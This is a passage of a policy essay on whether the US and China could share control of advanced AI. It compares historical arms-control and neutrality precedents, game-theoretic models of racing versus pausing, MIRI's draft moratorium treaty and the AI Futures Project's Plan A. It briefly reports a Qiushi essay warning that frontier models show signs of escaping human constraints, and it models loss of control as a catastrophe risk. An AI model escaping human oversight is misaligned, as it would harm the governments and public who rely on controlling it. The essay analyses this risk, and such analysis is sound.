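Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, countries would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Two committees would study the exchange of scientific information and ways to prevent misuse, and the veto would remain.

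Washington was never likely to accept the Soviet proposal. American conventional forces were shrinking fast while Soviet troops remained in Europe. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, explains that the United States wouldn't give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Moscow didn't expect agreement and made the proposal mainly for propaganda.

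The United States' main advantage was the bomb and the Soviet Union's was secrecy, and each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which Moscow held only two cards: the Americans didn't know how far Soviet atomic science had got or how much uranium the country had. Under the American plan, Moscow would reveal both before Washington decided whether to continue negotiating.

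The Soviet position softened a little. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any kind of verification. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes the cables that followed. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

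On 30 December the commission approved a report containing the American proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Gromyko insisted that a ban on atomic weapons should come first, according to a cable from Australian diplomats, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946). The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council.

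Gromyko made the Soviet case at greater length in February 1947, calling the American proposals one-sided and objecting that they would postpone a ban indefinitely (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He cited the existing agreements against poison gas and germ warfare to show that a ban was possible. But those agreements had no inspectors and depended largely on the fear of retaliation in kind. If the United States had secretly kept a few atomic bombs under a ban, or the Soviet Union had secretly built some, the other side would have had none to retaliate with.

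### Why the offer failed

The terms were bad enough to explain a Soviet refusal. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its mines and laboratories while the United States went on making bombs. Skobel'tsyn expected any international authority to be "in reality, probably… American". Inspectors might also have helped an attacker. Several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and for a time even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten war. American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet facilities, and a survey would have shown them where to aim.

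Distrust was already growing before the offer. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, warned Truman in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* of a secret arms race "of a rather desperate character". In a July 1946 letter, which History Matters reproduces, Wallace asked Truman to consider how American actions looked from abroad, and listed the atomic tests at Bikini, the continued production of bombs, and the air bases from which American planes could reach half the globe. Americans also had grievances, including Soviet conduct in Poland, Romania and Iran, and Soviet atomic spying.

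Distrust also made it harder to agree on the order of steps, because both governments treated every intermediate stage as a possible trap. If they had trusted each other, they could have accepted a few years of imbalance.

The third possibility is that Stalin would have built the bomb whatever the terms. He began a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko was sure Stalin would have insisted on having his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt Stalin would have agreed to any form of international control. They think that several causes were each enough to produce the failure, and that better negotiators wouldn't have changed the result. A different result would have required something more drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength.

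The evidence about Stalin is strong, but it doesn't quite prove that no terms would have worked. The Soviet programme's starting date shows only that the Baruch Plan didn't cause it. A leader who had no bomb, and whose rival had just used two, would probably have started a programme even if he preferred a world without atomic weapons. Gromyko also said he was certain because Stalin understood that Truman wouldn't give up atomic weapons, and someone in a trust dilemma reasons the same way. To tell whether Stalin would have refused any terms or simply distrusted Truman, we would need to know how he would have answered an offer to disarm both sides at the same pace, which nobody made. His dislike of foreign inspectors suggests he would have refused that too.

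American officials weren't eager to share either. The consultants expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years, but many in government expected to stay ahead for a long time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, didn't think Soviet industry could match it, and in 1948 he still compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. He also believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

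In 1946, Stalin thought he could catch up with the United States and Groves thought he couldn't, so each expected to do well enough without a deal. Groves, whose country was ahead, was wrong. Overconfidence had the same effect in the earlier example where Washington and Beijing both stayed out of a project that would have benefited them.

### Territory that rivals agreed to leave alone

Great powers have been more willing to accept neutral status for a place than for a weapon. Belgium is the oldest example here and the only one that ended in war.

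Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. Its ports face England, and its plains offer an easy route between France and Germany, so each of the powers around it worried that another would take control. In the Treaty of London of 1839, Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia recognised and guaranteed Belgium's permanent neutrality. They needed no inspectors, because everyone would notice an army crossing the border. Belgium also had its own army and, later, strong forts. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed a treaty with each of them, promising to help defend Belgium if the other invaded, and both countries stayed out of Belgium.

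Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914. Its war plan depended on defeating France within weeks, before Russia could fight at full strength, and the quickest way around the French border forts ran through Belgium. Britain detected the violation and declared war the same day, but German commanders expected to win in the west before the small British army could make much difference. Belgian neutrality had lasted 75 years because violating it was rarely worth a war with the other guarantors, and it collapsed when Germany, itself a guarantor, decided that a few weeks' head start could win a war.

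That is an uncomfortable precedent for AI. If a short lead could be decisive, a government might break an agreement openly, and better inspection wouldn't stop it.

Austria's neutrality has lasted much longer than its designers could have counted on. American, British, French and Soviet troops occupied the country in 1945. Western governments feared that the Soviet zone would become a separate communist state, as happened in Germany, and Moscow feared that Austria would join NATO or unite with West Germany. In 1955 the four powers agreed to leave, and the Austrian State Treaty prohibited union with Germany. Austria had promised Moscow it would be neutral, and it then passed a constitutional law against joining military alliances or hosting foreign bases.

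Each side could check Austria's neutrality from its embassy in Vienna, since alliances are public and foreign garrisons are hard to hide. The terms were also fairly even. All four armies left within months of the treaty, so neither side had to withdraw first and hope the other would follow. Austria paid the Soviet Union $150 million in goods for businesses that the Soviets had taken over as German property. Side payments like this can make a deal acceptable. NATO lost a convenient land route between West Germany and Italy, but it could manage without one.

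Austrian neutrality was also limited. The country had a market economy, held free elections and joined the European Union in 1995, but it has stayed out of NATO. Moscow cared most about keeping Western armies out and tolerated the rest. The arrangement might have been less stable if Austria had held something that could decide the Cold War.

By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed territory in Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them. When Soviet scientists set up stations in the sector that Australia claimed, Australian officials worried that military bases might follow. In 1959, twelve countries, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty, which froze the territorial claims and banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions.

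The Antarctic Treaty gave each of its twelve original signatories the right to inspect any station at any time and to observe the whole continent from the air. American inspectors visited Soviet stations in 1964. The Soviet Union had resisted this kind of access at home, where inspectors might have found other secrets. In Antarctica, inspectors could learn little except whether the Soviet Union was complying, and Coe and Vaynman expect arms control to work under that condition.

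The Antarctic Treaty still holds, but it has never faced a severe test. Antarctica is remote and expensive to supply, and in 1959 nobody had found anything there worth fighting a war over. Freezing the territorial claims also let every government avoid admitting that it had lost. The United States and China might find a similar arrangement useful, since neither would want to announce that it had given up on leading in AI.

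### Intelsat without the Soviet Union

In each of these places, rivals mainly had to promise not to do something. A neutral AI project would also have to build something and keep building it. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that inspired MacAskill's plan for AGI, shows that a multinational project can do this.

The United States had several motives for starting Intelsat, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). It was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and wanted a quick victory. It also wanted to spread American influence in developing countries before the Soviet Union could reach them, and to keep the telephone company AT&T from creating a private monopoly. Congress set up a company called COMSAT in 1962 to work with other countries. Two years later, the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and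 Australia founded Intelsat.

Members' votes depended on their expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic, including long-distance calls within the United States, such as those to Hawaii. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. For important decisions it also needed the support of members holding another 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. On some questions, including budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans couldn't block such a decision forever.

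Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Members had free access to its inventions and technical data. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they settled for the best terms they could get.

The United States also kept its promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its votes at 40%, and COMSAT lost the management of the system after a transition period. This is an encouraging precedent for the commitment problem, because the strongest member gave up power after the technology had succeeded. But the United States needed other countries to build ground stations, or at least to allow them, because a satellite network is worth very little without other countries to connect. A state with a decisive advantage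 in AI might not need anyone's cooperation.

The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat during these years. It had little international telephone traffic, so it would have had few votes. An American company managed the system, and Washington had created it partly to beat the Soviets. In 1971 the Soviet Union and eight other communist countries founded Intersputnik, in which each member had one vote. Intersputnik stayed small, but it gave its members a network that American officials could not shut down.

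Forethought calls Intelsat a proof of concept for a multinational project in a commercially and strategically important technology. That is reasonable for allies, but the precedent suggests that rivals may not join, because the Soviet Union, the trailing superpower, responded to the US-led project by building its own. Having two systems was harmless because armed forces had separate satellites and a better telephone network couldn't defeat the Soviet Union. If Beijing responded to an allied AGI project by building a Chinese one, the race would continue.

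### How AI compares

| Case | Size of the prize | Ease of checking | Was one side already ahead? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Very large | Hard, especially inside the Soviet Union | Yes, the United States had the only bombs | The Soviet Union refused |
| Belgium, 1839 | Modest in peacetime, large in a war | Very easy | No single power | Held for 75 years, then Germany invaded |
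| Austria, 1955 | Modest | Easy | No, both sides had troops there | Still neutral |
| Antarctica, 1959 | Small | Easy, with inspections anywhere | No | Still in force |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Moderate | Little to check | Yes, the United States | Worked for allies, but the Soviet Union stayed out |

Five cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, especially because the favourable ones tend to occur together. They do suggest that a neutral AI project would be more like the atomic plan than like Austria or Antarctica.

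States could gain more from AI than they stood to gain in any of these cases. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons have less and less strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, and they see no obvious point at which the same would happen with AI. The economic stakes are also higher, because businesses already depend on AI, whereas cheap atomic power was still a hope in 1946. Countries could leave Antarctica almost empty without giving up much, but few would agree to leave AI undeveloped. A neutral project would therefore have to supply the benefits of AI, as the Atomic Development Authority was meant to do for atomic energy.

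The danger of AI is harder to see in advance than that of atomic weapons. By the time Baruch spoke, the American and Soviet governments knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, and they still couldn't agree. Officials deciding about superintelligence will probably have to rely on forecasts and laboratory tests. If they find these unconvincing, they will see less reason to share control of it.

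Checking compliance is much harder for AI than for armies or Antarctic bases. AI is easier to check than atomic energy in one respect, because advanced chips come from a few factories, while uranium is in the ground in many countries, including some where the experts of 1946 didn't expect to find enough. But it is harder in another, because a data centre has thousands of uses and a uranium mine has few. Applying the consultants' simplest rule, that anyone else doing the dangerous work is cheating, would require a ban on all large training runs outside the project, which MAGIC would impose. If a joint lab left other companies free to train large models, inspectors would again have to judge what each data centre was for.

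Ownership would also be more complicated with AI. The American government controlled its bomb plants in 1946 and could have transferred them by treaty. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so the government would have to persuade, pay or compel those companies before it could offer the systems to China.

The size of the lead gives more reason for hope, because a smaller gap makes it easier to find an order of steps that both sides can accept. The Soviet Union was four years behind on the bomb and had no nuclear weapons to protect it during the transition. China seems to be less than a year behind in AI and already has a nuclear arsenal. It could join a project in stages without being defenceless at any of them, and the United States would be giving up a lead of months rather than years. However, a few months of AI-driven research could make the gap much larger before the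 negotiators had finished.

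## Other ways to deny a rival the lead

A government that dreads its rival's victory can try to prevent it without joining a neutral project. The two governments could agree on a moratorium, meaning a halt to the development of more capable AI, or they could let their own companies carry on under a shared speed limit. If either arrangement gives the same protection at a lower price, a neutral project isn't worth the trouble, even if it would be better than racing. (Stalemate through sabotage is another alternative, but it is attractive only if it stays peaceful.)

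### When a pause is in a state's interest

Critics of a moratorium often argue that each state would do better by continuing, whatever its rival did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines that claim with a model of two states competing to build superintelligence. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would be a catastrophe for both states. A state that pauses takes every precaution and runs no such risk.

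The result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, *Δ*, is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, is relative to the value of a safe win. If *C* is 2, losing control is twice as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, makes the contest less predictable. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*Δ*/*σ*)).

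Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *s* the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85. Racing gives a boost *B*, equal to (1 − *s*)/*σ*. If its rival pauses, a state also prefers to pause when

*C* ≥ *qW*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1

If its rival races, it still prefers to pause when

*C* ≥ *qsW*(*e*^*B* − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". The table applies their formulas with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1.

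| World | What the states do | *C* if they are equal | *C* if the leader has an 88% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the trailing state races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues say the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are evenly matched, because racing can then decide the winner. Racing against an equal that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A leader that already has a 95% chance would gain less than four percentage points.

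Their formulas support the slightly different conclusion that a moderate lead is worse than exact equality. The range of *C* in which both states are bound to race is widest, reaching up to 3.1, when the leader has about a 79% chance of winning. The trailing state then has more reason to race than an equal would, because only the winner's carelessness can cause a catastrophe in this model, and a state that will probably lose adds less danger by racing. With a 21% chance, it can gain 33 points by racing against a leader that has paused, and it adds a catastrophe risk of about 8%. An equal would gain 32 points and add 12%. If the earlier rough estimate of America's chances, 57% to 66%, is right, China would join a pause only if it thought losing control was at least 2 to 2.4 times as bad as winning is good.

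These thresholds move a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Assumption, for two equal states | They can pause together if *C* is above | One would pause alone if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *σ* is 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* is 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk but is no faster than in the baseline | 0.3 | 3.1 |

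In the fifth row, a state surprisingly becomes less willing to pause alone when racing gets more dangerous. In the model, going faster means taking more risk, so doubling the risk also doubles the boost, and a state that pauses alone is then almost certain to lose. When the boost is held fixed, as in the last row, more danger makes pausing more attractive in both cases.

In the running example, winning was worth 100, losing 0 and a catastrophe −100, so *C* was 1. Two equal states would race under the baseline assumptions but could pause together if *σ* were 0.2. The model therefore shows that a moratorium can serve a state's interests, but not that it does so now. Roussel and colleagues point to polls, expert statements and summits as signs that people think losing control would be worse than they used to. These are signs of growing worry, but they don't measure *C*, which nobody has measured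 for a government.

Two states that "pause" in this model also keep competing, but carefully, and one of them still wins. When *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing, which is one reason a trailing state is so hard to persuade to pause. Sharing the prize would lower *W*. With *C* at 1, as in the running example, two equal states could pause together if *W* were below about 0.77. This is a point in favour of a neutral project, although the model doesn't include one.

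### The bargain in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a real halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and required approval for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. (Sixteen H100s would take roughly five years to reach the upper limit.)

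The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable. The draft defends this ban on the grounds that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After five more years at that rate, a single H100 could do in about four months what takes 10^24 operations today, and no inspector could find every H100. The coalition would have to watch the people able to do such research, who number in the thousands or tens of thousands by the draft's estimate.

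Both countries would keep the AI they already use and could continue developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The United States would give up its lead, as the draft acknowledges. American companies could still run their existing models but couldn't build on them. China would give up much of its secrecy and its chance of overtaking the United States, in return for an equal place on the council that runs the agreement. This resembles the exchange that failed in 1946, in which the United States would have given up the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union would have opened its borders. The new offer is somewhat better because neither side would have to stop while the other continued.

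The two governments would also have to stop everyone else. The draft estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure. It would impose export controls and sanctions on those that refused, and could go further to disrupt a project aimed at superintelligence. The halt needs little trust between Washington and Beijing, since each could verify the other's conduct itself, but they would have to act as partners against third countries for a long time, possibly decades.

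The draft rejects a joint global project on the grounds that nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, no matter who runs the project. But its conditions for ending the halt include a cautious, globally monitored development project and years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. A neutral project might therefore follow a halt instead of replacing it.

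### What giving up AI would cost

Goldstein and Salib's objection to AI disarmament also applies to a moratorium. They call disarmament "a nonstarter" because a country that gives up AI loses much more than one that gives up missiles. They expect AI's civilian uses to matter even more than its military ones.

This is a good argument against abolishing AI, but a weaker one against freezing it. Under the MIRI draft, hospitals and businesses would keep today's models and could spend years learning to use them well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks that even AI frozen at its 2026 level would change society as much as the internet did, over about 20 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A freeze would prevent later improvements, or only delay them if the moratorium ended. Even a delay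 would matter to patients who need a cure in the meantime, and politicians would find it hard to defend.

The joint lab avoids this loss, but it could make the danger arrive sooner. Pooling the two countries' best researchers, ideas and chips would speed up progress towards superintelligence. Goldstein and Salib argue that the lab could proceed carefully, because neither country would fear falling behind the other. But it has to remain the best lab in the world, so it would still be racing against every private company outside it.

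If the lab's haste raised its risk of catastrophe to 20%, compared with 15% in the race, the project would be worth only 28 to each state in the running example. A leader would then join only if its chance of winning was below about 51%, down from 83% when the project's risk was 3%. A joint lab can go slowly only if everyone else's training runs are limited. MAGIC includes such limits, but the original joint-lab proposal doesn't.

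### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends limiting the pace of AI development without creating a joint lab. In its scenario, called Plan A, American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan aims to have companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence instead of racing each other in secrecy" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026).

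Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. They then set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it for both countries at the same time. Existing companies, such as Anthropic and DeepSeek, train the models. In the mid-2030s everyone stops advancing AI at about the level of the best human experts, and the systems built by then work on alignment under heavy guard. If they don't solve it, the pause continues.

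Under Plan A, companies would publish their training methods and much else about their research, but not their model weights. Rivals could then check each other's work and catch up. This resembles the case in Gan's model where every lab publishes immediately and none has a reason to hurry, so Plan A might remove most of the pressure to race without requiring rivals to share a laboratory. Each government would regulate its own companies, so there would be no central project for a host country to seize.

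If both countries' computing power grew at the same capped rate, an American advantage of three to one would stay three to one, and the United States could run three times as many copies of an equally good model. The joint lab is meant to remove this inequality, which could matter more to Beijing than who employs the researchers.

Plan A could also make things worse if it collapsed. By the time a deal broke down, the two countries might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when they signed it, so a new race would be much faster. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that this matters most to people who are fairly optimistic about what would happen without a deal. A faster race can't add much to a 99% chance of extinction, but if the chance is 10% because a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow, stockpiling chips could raise it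 a great deal.

The plan's solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each rival could destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal, either with a remote switch or by sending troops to the third country where they stood. American data centres might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that troops could shut them down without invading a superpower. Davidson would prefer to stop building data centres and let software improve. Kokotajlo calls that reasonable, but points out that a government can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. Extra chips would also make it easier to use safety methods that need more computing.

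A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says the scenario details how the rivals could ruin each other's data centres but gives no procedure for settling a disagreement before they do. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until Xi Jinping gives way. The essay compares this to regularly scheduling a Cuban missile crisis. It adds that radar can detect a nuclear launch, whereas evidence of a dangerous AI would come from experts who disagree, and that a country less dependent on chips might start the mutual destruction of data centres to gain an advantage.

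One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be much better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better procedure. That's a fair point, but a government deciding whether to put its economy within its rival's reach would surely want the procedure first. A joint lab would need one too, since two equal members can deadlock over the same question.

The essay also gives two reasons to doubt that China would want such an intrusive deal: it leads in so many other industries, and it may not believe that an eight-month lag could be fatal. The same Plan A author accepted that this would weaken China's motive, but noted that a closer race would give the United States more reason to agree. Alexander expects China to see the deal as an "enforced tie" in a race it is losing. In the bargaining examples, too, the trailing state was usually easier to persuade.

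Kokotajlo doesn't think the two governments would have to trust each other. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials were in constant contact about a shared task while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets. The comparison is helpful for understanding cooperation without trust, but those two governments had a common enemy that was visibly attacking them, and their cooperation ended soon after that enemy was defeated.

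The AI Futures Project put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### Which beliefs favour which arrangement

| | Joint lab | Moratorium (MIRI's draft) | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Confidence in a shared staff and shared decisions | Little confidence in the rival's word, but a long partnership against third countries | Little confidence in the rival's word, but constant agreement about what is safe |
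| Checking | No member has a better secret project | Where the chips are, what they do, and what researchers work on | Where the chips are, and what every frontier lab is doing |
| Sacrifice | The leader's lead | More capable general AI, perhaps for decades | The leader's lead, many trade secrets, and about ten years' delay to superintelligence |

In the running example, suppose a lasting moratorium is worth 40 to each state, because neither dominates the other and both keep today's AI. Further progress, through a joint lab or Plan A, adds 20 in civilian benefits if nothing goes wrong, for a total of 60 as before. A state would then prefer progress only if it believes the risk of catastrophe is low enough to justify that gain.

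| What further progress adds | What a catastrophe is worth | Progress beats a lasting moratorium if its risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −100 | 12.5% |
| 60 | −100 | 30% |
| 5 | −100 | 3.4% |
| 20 | −1,000 | 1.9% |

People who think that losing control could mean extinction, and who count future generations, will use something like the last row or worse. They would need to be very sure a project was safe before preferring it to a halt. Goldstein and Salib's point about medicines and wealth supports something like the second row. The 3% risk assumed earlier for a neutral project is low enough to prefer the project to a halt in every row but the last. Kokotajlo's 15% for Plan A is low enough only in the second row.

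Kokotajlo nevertheless prefers Plan A to a moratorium, mainly because a moratorium might not last. Alexander gives the example of the nuclear deal with Iran, which held for barely two years. With a 15% risk, Plan A is worth 36 in the first row's terms. If a failed moratorium leads to an even race with the same risk, worth 27.5, Plan A is better once the moratorium has more than about a 32% chance of failing. Kokotajlo thinks a race would more likely than not end in loss of control. If the race carries a 50% risk, it is worth −25, and the threshold falls to about 6%. A greater fear of losing control therefore strengthens the case for a halt only if the halt is likely enough to hold.

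Whether such an agreement holds depends largely on how well states can check for hidden projects. A hidden project is most dangerous under a moratorium, because everyone else has stopped. Under Plan A, or with a joint lab, the open projects can keep advancing and stay ahead. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that perhaps a million of about 20 million chips are untraced, which is closer to 5%, though governments could search harder than researchers can. A hidden project could also copy the methods published under Plan A. A joint lab could keep its methods from outsiders, though not necessarily from its members' spies.

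In 80,000 Hours' interview, Kokotajlo describes about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. In three or four of them, the players shut down most data centres and set up an international consortium to rebuild AI development slowly, while the United States, China or both ran a small secret project on smuggled chips. The games ended before anyone learned whether the secret projects mattered. This is weak evidence, because the players were imagining their roles, but it suggests that a slowdown could continue despite some cheating.

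A moratorium is best for a government that thinks AI is very hard to control, can wait for the benefits, and trusts its ability to find chips and watch researchers. Plan A suits one that thinks a decade of careful work could solve the control problem and expects to settle disputes with its rival along the way. The joint lab suits a government that worries more about domination than about losing control of AI, wants the benefits soon, and can't accept a rival with more computing power. If that government also fears losing control, it would have to add limits on training outside the lab, which would require most of the checking that the other two arrangements need.

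## What governments have said and done

If the argument for a neutral project is right about governments, a leading state that expects to win should resist one, the trailing state should be more willing, and countries with no chance of winning should want one most. What governments say is weak evidence of this, because a government will usually say whatever gets it better terms. Decisions that cost money or give up an advantage are stronger evidence.

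### Washington wants to stay ahead

President Trump talks as if he thinks the United States has a good chance of winning the AI race. In September 2026 he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that he also dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. A year earlier his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. That position rules out a project under the United Nations, but not necessarily a lab that the US and Chinese governments own themselves.

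American export controls are better evidence, because they have cost American companies billions of dollars in sales. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government considering sharing its computing power with China would be unlikely to impose these restrictions.

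But the US government hasn't acted as if the next few years will be decisive. It still licenses sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, to Chinese companies. A government that expected superintelligence soon and thought it would be decisive would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips to build it. American policy fits a government that values its lead for ordinary commercial and military reasons and perhaps doubts that anyone will gain a decisive advantage. As the earlier calculations showed, that doubt weakens the case for racing, but it also weakens the fear that was supposed to make a neutral project attractive.

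In 2026, the RAND Corporation advised Washington to keep its "freedom of action". The running example shows why this appeals to a leader. Suppose the leader will soon learn whether its chance of winning is 90% or 50%, and thinks the two are equally likely. With the shared catastrophe included, racing is worth 61.5 if the chance is 90% and 27.5 if it is 50%, while the project is worth 55.2. If the leader had to choose now, it would join. If it can wait, it will race at 90% and join at 50%, which is worth about 58 on average.

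Joining immediately is worth 55.2 to both states, but the trailing state can expect only about 24 if the leader waits. The trailing state therefore has good reason to press for an early deal and to make clear that the offer won't stay open. The leader should join now if it sees more than about a 23% chance that its rival will refuse by the time the leader wants to join.

### China is cautious, and catching up

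China publicly favours cooperation more, as one would expect of a trailing state if the argument is right. In September Xi told Trump that their countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with the two powers also holding their own talks.

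In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Li presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help poorer countries benefit from AI. It wouldn't build frontier models or stop China from building them, so it isn't a neutral project in the sense used here. American officials would distrust an organisation that China founded and hosted, much as Chinese officials would distrust an American-led AGI project.

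In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further than earlier official writing by warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If China's leaders believe the warning, they should see less value in racing, whatever their chances of winning. But one essay is thin evidence that they do, and the Party may also want foreigners to read it.

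China's economic planning agency announced the same month that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. A law that delayed Chinese models would be convincing evidence of restraint, because it would put China at a disadvantage. So far the agency has only announced plans, and a law about content or consumer safety would reveal little about China's position on superintelligence.

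The evidence on whether China is racing to superintelligence is mixed. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has long described AGI as the company's goal. The heads of AI labs in both China and the US now talk more openly about preparing for AGI, according to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. Washington also accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, according to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. But a company's ambitions aren't a government's, and copying is a sensible way to catch up whether or not a country seeks dominance.

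China's official targets are mostly about using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, which is an odd way to seek a monopoly. (They may do it because they are behind and need users, in which case they could stop once they were ahead.)

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200 chip as the country tries to develop its own supply, and thought China was probably many years behind in chipmaking. A government that expected the race to end in two or three years would buy every chip it could get. China seems to prefer building its own supply, even if that slows its AI development now. It may also fear that Washington would cut off the H200, and some Chinese companies could rent better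 chips abroad until the new restrictions. The low orders are therefore evidence against an all-out race, but they don't rule out a serious effort.

Each government also treats calls for restraint from the other country as a trick. After Amodei called for a slowdown and urged the United States to keep its chip controls, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times described the proposal as a Cold War playbook. Trump thought the same kind of warning would help China. The proposals might well have favoured the other side in each case. But if each government discounts every warning that reaches it through its rival, evidence of a shared danger will do less to bring them together than the calculations imply.

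### What Trump and Xi agreed

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results modest, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as closer to preparation for negotiations than to negotiation itself. Malay Mail (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, officials held what China's commerce ministry called a first dialogue on AI, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

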